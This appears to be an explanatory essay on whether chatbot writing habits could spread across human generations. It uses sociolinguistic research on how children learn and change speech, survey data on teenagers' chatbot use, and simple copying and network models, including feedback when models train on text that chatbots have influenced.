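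A writer can get rid of patterns she hasn't noticed in a chatbot's draft by starting again in her own words. One of Baumler and colleagues' participants added two lines of her own to a draft, which raised its similarity to her unaided writing from 0.57 to 0.80. But if a writer has already picked up a habit from the chatbot, such as using many "-ing" clauses, she will repeat it in the new version.

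## Could chatbot style pass from one generation to the next?

A writer who picks up the habit of using "-ing" clauses from a chatbot may keep it for life. The habit will outlast her only if younger people learn it too, from her, from one another, or from chatbots that still write that way. Linguists have studied how children learn their elders' speech and then change it.

### How children inherit a language and change it

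In *Transmission and diffusion* (2007), Labov argues that children who learn a language pattern from the people who raise them (transmission) keep its finer rules, while adults who pick it up through contact between communities (diffusion) lose some of them. He attributes the difference to children's greater ability to learn language.

One of his examples is the vowel in words like "cat" and "can". Traditional New York City speech has two versions, and the choice depends on the next consonant, the grammar and a list of exceptions. The noun in "a tin can", for instance, has a different vowel from the verb in "I can". Children of New York families learn the whole system. When it spread to Albany, Cincinnati, New Orleans and northern New Jersey, speakers picked up only some of the rules. People in St. Louis likewise borrowed individual vowels from Chicago without the wider pattern that connects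 them.

Adults may not be poorer learners, though. Parents and children talk constantly, while adults from different cities meet only occasionally, and this difference in contact could explain much of the contrast.

This process can change a language only if children do more than copy. In *Tracking Linguistic Change in Childhood*, Smith and Holmes-Elliott (2022) followed 14 children in Buckie, a Scottish fishing town. Speakers there were increasingly replacing the "t" in words like "water" and "bottle" with a glottal stop, a catch in the throat. The researchers recorded the children at home with their mothers at ages two to four, and again at 11 to 13.

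| Speakers | Share of "t" sounds replaced |
|---|---|
| Mothers talking to their young children, 2003–2004 | 67% |
| Their children, aged 2–4 | 60% |
| The same children, aged 11–13 | 88% |
| Other local adults aged 35–55, 2012–2013 | 75% |

The small children mostly sounded like their mothers, with a mother-child correlation of 0.74. By 11 to 13, all 14 used the glottal stop more than before, and 12 used it at least 80% of the time. Labov calls this *incrementation*, in which each new group of children and adolescents carries a change further than the adults they learned from. They can do this by noticing that older children use a form more than adults do, then moving in the same direction. Some of the increase in Buckie may reflect the setting, since the older children were talking to an interviewer about games and friends, but that alone would not easily explain a rise in all 14.

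The children didn't extend every part of the pattern. Buckie's adults also used the glottal stop about half the time in words like "sometimes" and "nineteen", which is unusual in Britain, but nine of the 14 children never did at ages 11 to 13. Smith and Holmes-Elliott suggest that the children either never learned this local habit or dropped it for the more widespread pronunciation.

### Does chatbot influence look more like transmission or diffusion?

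So far, the spread of chatbot style looks much more like diffusion. Chatbots mainly reach people who already speak a language, and the best evidence that people adopt chatbot style is for single words. Someone can start saying "meticulous" without picking up GPT-4o's dense noun phrases or its avoidance of passives. If Labov's findings about vowels also hold for style, which nobody has established, adults would adopt the noticeable features but not most of the system they belong to.

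Children also start learning local speech before most of them use a chatbot. Roberts found in *Hitting a moving target* that three- and four-year-olds in Philadelphia had already acquired most of the sound changes then under way in the city. Parents and other carers could still pass on words they had picked up from chatbots.

A form that arrives through contact can later be passed down to children. *The Interaction of Transmission and Diffusion in the Spread of Linguistic Forms* examines four generations of African American speakers in Springville, a rural community in Texas. One feature was habitual "be", as in "she be working", meaning she usually works. Its use didn't grow steadily across the generations. Local people picked it up through contact with adolescents from elsewhere, and signs that it was being passed down appeared only in the youngest generation.

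Incrementation is a less likely route for rare words. Children can carry a change further only if they can tell which way it is going, and for that they must hear the form often from people of different ages. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "boast" occurred about twice per million words after 2022. If a child heard 20,000 words a day from other people, a figure invented for illustration, she would hear "boast" about 14 times a year at that rate, too seldom to notice that teenagers use it more than their parents. In Buckie, by contrast, almost every sentence contains a "t" that speakers could replace.

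A chatbot also doesn't belong to an age group, so a child can't tell from its prose whether a form is coming into fashion or going out. Labov argues in *What is to be learned* (2012) that children aim for the general pattern of their community's speech rather than any one person's. By that argument, a chatbot would influence young children mostly by changing how the people around them talk.

### Writing follows a different path

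Children learn to talk from the people around them, but they learn to write years later and mostly at school. Teachers correct them, give them texts to imitate and sometimes state the rules. People also keep learning to write as adults, for example when a law student learns to draft a contract or a doctoral student writes a first paper. Adults can revise their writing slowly and look things up, so Labov's reason for expecting them to lose the finer rules applies less to writing than to speech.

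A generation of writers can also be much shorter than a generation of speakers. New doctoral students learn from papers published in the last few years, then write papers that the next students read, so a cycle might take five years instead of 25. Estimates of model use in scientific papers suggest that much of what these students read already contains text written by language models, so a scientist who never uses a chatbot could still learn to write partly from chatbot prose.

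At school, the influence could go either way. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) gives the 2024 figure as 26%, but the earlier question covered only ChatGPT. According to Pew figures quoted in CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% did a little.

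Pupils who read a chatbot's explanation and then write their own answer have a style to imitate and get practice writing, while those who hand in the chatbot's text get little practice in any style. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* reports that 38% of teenagers who use AI say it leads them to come up with fewer ideas of their own, and 39% feel they miss out on learning when AI completes their assignments. Pupils who delegate the most writing might therefore leave school with a poorly developed style of their own rather than a chatbot's style.

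Teachers can also counteract chatbots' influence. A teacher who dislikes "delve" can ban it from essays in one lesson, whereas parents have much less success correcting a child's glottal stops.

### How much chatbot language young people meet

Surveys from 2026 show that children start using chatbots early. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026) describes a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of the nine-year-olds, 36% had used a chatbot or AI companion, compared with 55% of the 11-year-olds and 73% of the 13-year-olds. Nearly half of the teenagers used AI in their free time at least once a week, and those who had used it the day before reported spending about an hour on it.

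Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,204 people in the same age range. Of those aged 9 to 12, 58% had used a chatbot, as had 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Pew found that about three in ten American teenagers used chatbots every day. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) puts daily use at 46% in Brazil and 20% in France.

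Records from phones and tablets suggest much lighter use. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) analysed data from a parental monitoring app for 6,488 people aged 4 to 17, collected between September 2024 and April 2025. About 32% had used a generative AI app, including half of those aged 15 to 17 but only 12 of the 215 aged 4 to 7. Users averaged 2.4 minutes a day, and the median was about 11 seconds. A small group used these apps far more, and one person averaged nearly three hours a day.

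The app and the survey measured different things. The app mostly recorded time spent typing, so it missed much of the time spent reading answers. It also covered only devices where parents had installed it. Its average included days without any use, while the survey's figure of an hour came only from people who had used AI the day before. Use has also grown since early 2025.

The effect on young people's language depends on what share of the words they hear and read comes from chatbots. The next table estimates that share, assuming an invented figure of 20,000 words a day from people and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

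| Daily reading of chatbot text | Words | Share of all input |
|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds (median user in the device records) | 45 | 0.2% |
| 2.4 minutes (average user in the device records) | 590 | 2.9% |
| 9 minutes | 2,200 | 10% |
| 30 minutes (half of an hour's session) | 7,500 | 27% |

A regular user could therefore reach a share of 10%, but that was probably well above the average for teenagers in early 2025. The table also leaves out chatbot text that teenagers see on websites and in other people's messages.

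Measuring chatbot use doesn't show whether young people's language is changing. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children every year, but the survey asks about habits and feelings, not how children write or speak. A study like the one in Buckie could show whether their language is changing if linguists recorded three-year-olds and their parents now and returned when the children were 12, in 2035.

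### A simple copying model

Suppose that a learner uses a variant exactly as often as she meets it. Let *x* be how often the older generation uses it, *m* how often chatbots use it, and *a* the share of the learner's input that comes from chatbots. The next generation's rate is then

new *x* = (1 − *a*)*x* + *am*

The numbers here are illustrative. If people use the variant 10% of the time, chatbots use it 50% of the time, and chatbots supply a tenth of the input, the next generation will use it 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 17.6% for the second generation and 20.8% for the third.

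| Generation | Chatbots stay at 50% | Chatbots drop to 5% after the first step | Chatbots stay at 50% but supply only 1% of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First | 14% | 14% | 10.4% |
| Second | 17.6% | 13.1% | 10.8% |
| Third | 20.8% | 12.3% | 11.2% |

If nothing else changed, people would eventually reach the chatbots' rate, however small *a* was. But if chatbots supplied a tenth of the input, each generation would close only a tenth of the remaining gap, so halving the gap would take between six and seven generations. For speech, that would be more than 150 years.

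The second column shows why a short burst of exposure has limited effects. When chatbots stop using the variant, the increase stops growing and then fades only slowly, because the first generation keeps using the variant and younger people learn it from them.

The model assumes that everyone meets the same mixture of human and chatbot language, and that language from a chatbot influences people as much as language from a friend. It also assumes that a variant has no social meaning, that chatbots don't learn from people, and that learners use each variant exactly as often as they encounter it. In scientific writing, chatbots could supply a much larger share of what learners read. If they supplied half of what new researchers in a field read, the variant's rate would rise from 10% to 30% in one step and to 40% in two, and each step might take only five years.

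### Learners don't copy in exact proportion

Researchers test the last assumption with *iterated learning*, in which one person's output becomes the next person's lesson. Vanmassenhove (2025) explains in *Losing our Tail, Again* that people prefer patterns that are simple and easy to compress, so a language can become more regular as it passes along the chain. In a 2008 experiment, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught people made-up names for moving coloured shapes, then taught each person's test answers to the next person. The languages became easier to learn and more systematic, although nobody had set out to improve them.

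A 2009 experiment by Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths is closer to the choice between "mug" and "cup". Learners saw objects that each had two made-up names. Each learner's bias towards using one name consistently was weak and easy to miss, but over a chain of learners the variation tended to disappear. Age may also matter. In a 2005 study by Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport, adults who learned an inconsistent artificial language largely reproduced its inconsistency, while children were more likely to impose a regular pattern.

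Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, use a formula that can include such a bias. For two equally useful variants, it becomes

chance of using the variant = *y*ᴶ / (*y*ᴶ + (1 − *y*)ᴶ)

where *y* is the share of the learner's input that contains the variant and *J* is how strongly she favours whatever is popular. When *J* is 1, she copies in exact proportion. When it is higher, she uses the majority form even more often than she meets it.

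In the example, a learner's first input contains the variant 14% of the time. If *J* is 1.1, she uses it about 12% of the time, and the next two generations reach 13.7% and 15.2%, compared with 17.6% and 20.8% under exact copying. If *J* is 1.5, her use falls to about 6%, below people's starting rate of 10%, even though chatbots use the variant more often than people did. A preference for the majority form therefore helps preserve established forms. It would help the chatbots' variant spread only once people encountered it more than half the time.

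The Buckie children, by contrast, used the glottal stop even more than their mothers, who already used it in most cases. But children may also increase their use of a less common form if it sounds young or fashionable, so we can't predict what they will do from a form's popularity alone.

### One source with many listeners

In the copying model, everyone has the same contact with chatbots, but real contact is uneven and some people never use one. Yakura and colleagues simulated how a variant could still reach non-users. Their simulation has 2,000 speakers, each connected to about six others, mostly near neighbours but some more distant. About 10% of the speakers start out preferring the variant that the chatbot will favour.

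At each step, a randomly chosen speaker adopts the preference of a randomly chosen contact. In 0.5% of steps, the speaker makes a fresh choice instead, with a 10% chance of picking the favoured variant. These fresh choices keep the population from settling permanently on one form. After 100 rounds, Yakura and colleagues add a source that always uses the variant, connect it to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers, and run 300 more rounds. For comparison, they run the same simulation with an ordinary speaker who has about six contacts and also never changes preference.

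The widely connected source raised the variant's use far more than the ordinary speaker did. Use also rose among speakers with no link to the source, because their contacts had copied the source. By analogy, someone who has never used ChatGPT could pick up its words from colleagues who have.

A rough calculation from the same settings shows how much depends on reach. A connected speaker has about seven contacts, including the source. If the source reaches a share *f* of the speakers, then about *f*/7 of all copying goes to it. Call this *h*. If the population mixes thoroughly, the variant's share eventually settles near

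(0.005 × 0.1 + *h*) / (0.005 + *h*)

| Committed source | Share of speakers who eventually use the variant |
|---|---|
| One ordinary speaker | 18% |
| Source connected to 0.5% of speakers | 21% |
| Source connected to 2% | 43% |
| Source connected to 5% | 63% |
| Source connected to 10% | 77% |

A source's advantage over a stubborn neighbour comes from the number of people it reaches. A source that reaches only ten people hardly does better than the neighbour, but ChatGPT has an enormous number of users.

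The simulation nevertheless exaggerates how easily a variant takes over. In a real town of 2,000 people, one resident who always said "sofa" would not come close to doubling the word's frequency. Speakers in the simulation also have almost nothing to pull them back to their old usage. If they made a fresh choice in 5% of steps instead of 0.5%, a source connected to a tenth of them would raise the variant to about 30%, not 77%. Simulated speakers also never tire of a form, and they copy the machine as readily as a friend. The simulation shows that indirect spread is possible and that reach matters, but it can't predict how many people in a real population will change.

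### When models learn from text that models have influenced

Chatbots learn from human writing, which increasingly includes chatbot text and perhaps habits that people picked up from chatbots. Newer models could learn these patterns and pass them back to people in a stronger form. Yakura and colleagues note that researchers had hoped original human language would keep models from drifting, but argue that people's language is no longer a fully independent check.

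The copying model can include this loop. Suppose training always multiplies the odds of a variant by nine. A chatbot trained on text that uses the variant 10% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9, then uses it at even odds, or 50% of the time. When people's rate reaches 14%, the next chatbot uses it about 59% of the time. People's rate then rises to 18.5%, instead of the 17.6% it would reach if chatbots stayed at 50%. After one more round it is 23.4% instead of 20.8%. The loop speeds up the change, but in these first rounds it contributes much less than the original exposure. It would be stronger if the training text also contained a lot of older chatbots' writing.

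Rare word forms may be more likely to disappear. Vanmassenhove describes experiments in which translation systems learned repeatedly from machine-translated text. When they translated the English word "president" into French, they used the masculine "président" more often than the feminine "présidente". After repeated training, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. The word is correct and sometimes necessary, but the systems had too few examples to keep producing it. This doesn't necessarily mean people will stop using the word, since French speakers can still hear it from one another.

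Bentley and colleagues studied arXiv abstracts and concluded that language models do not currently seem to reduce the variety of words in them. From 2023, the vocabulary grew faster than expected from earlier trends, and the most common words changed more from year to year. The evidence is limited because the comparison of common words covers only two yearly changes after 2022. The results also describe published texts, not the authors' own habits.

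Companies can also interrupt the loop. They control the late training stage that probably made "delve" so common, and GPT-5 uses the word less than scientists do, even though a lot of online text contained it by then. If people avoid a word in their own writing, it may also appear less often in later models' training data.

### What could stop it

Peers probably do the most to limit this, since older children tend to sound like their friends even when their parents speak differently. A feature of chatbot style would have to become normal among friends before it had much chance of lasting.

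Young people also seem to have little wish to identify with chatbots. In the October survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, only 11% of the teenagers who had used AI said they enjoyed it a lot. When the researchers asked which platform young people couldn't live without, 4% named ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube. This matters most for forms that people recognise as typical of AI, because adults already seem to avoid some of those. Habits that people don't notice could spread even if nobody wants to sound like a chatbot.

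Chatbots change much faster than generations do. For example, the use of "delve" fell quickly in OpenAI's models. A child born in 2022 will probably meet many versions of chatbot prose before her speech settles in late adolescence. One possible outcome Han lists is that people rapidly adopt and then drop chatbot words, which would make these words more like slang than like an accent.

Chatbots' influence weakens further if people use competing companies' models and those models differ. Suppose that half of a learner's chatbot reading comes from a model that uses a variant 50% of the time, and half from one that uses it 5% of the time. The average is 27.5%, and after three generations of exact copying people would use the variant 14.7% of the time instead of 20.8%. Competition doesn't weaken the influence if all the companies' models share a preference. Juzek found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's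 models share such preferences, though they overlap less with Google's.

These counterweights apply much more strongly to "delve" than to a widely shared preference for verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight". Models could keep that preference through many updates even as the particular words change, and a child could learn it from teachers, websites and classmates without associating it with chatbots.
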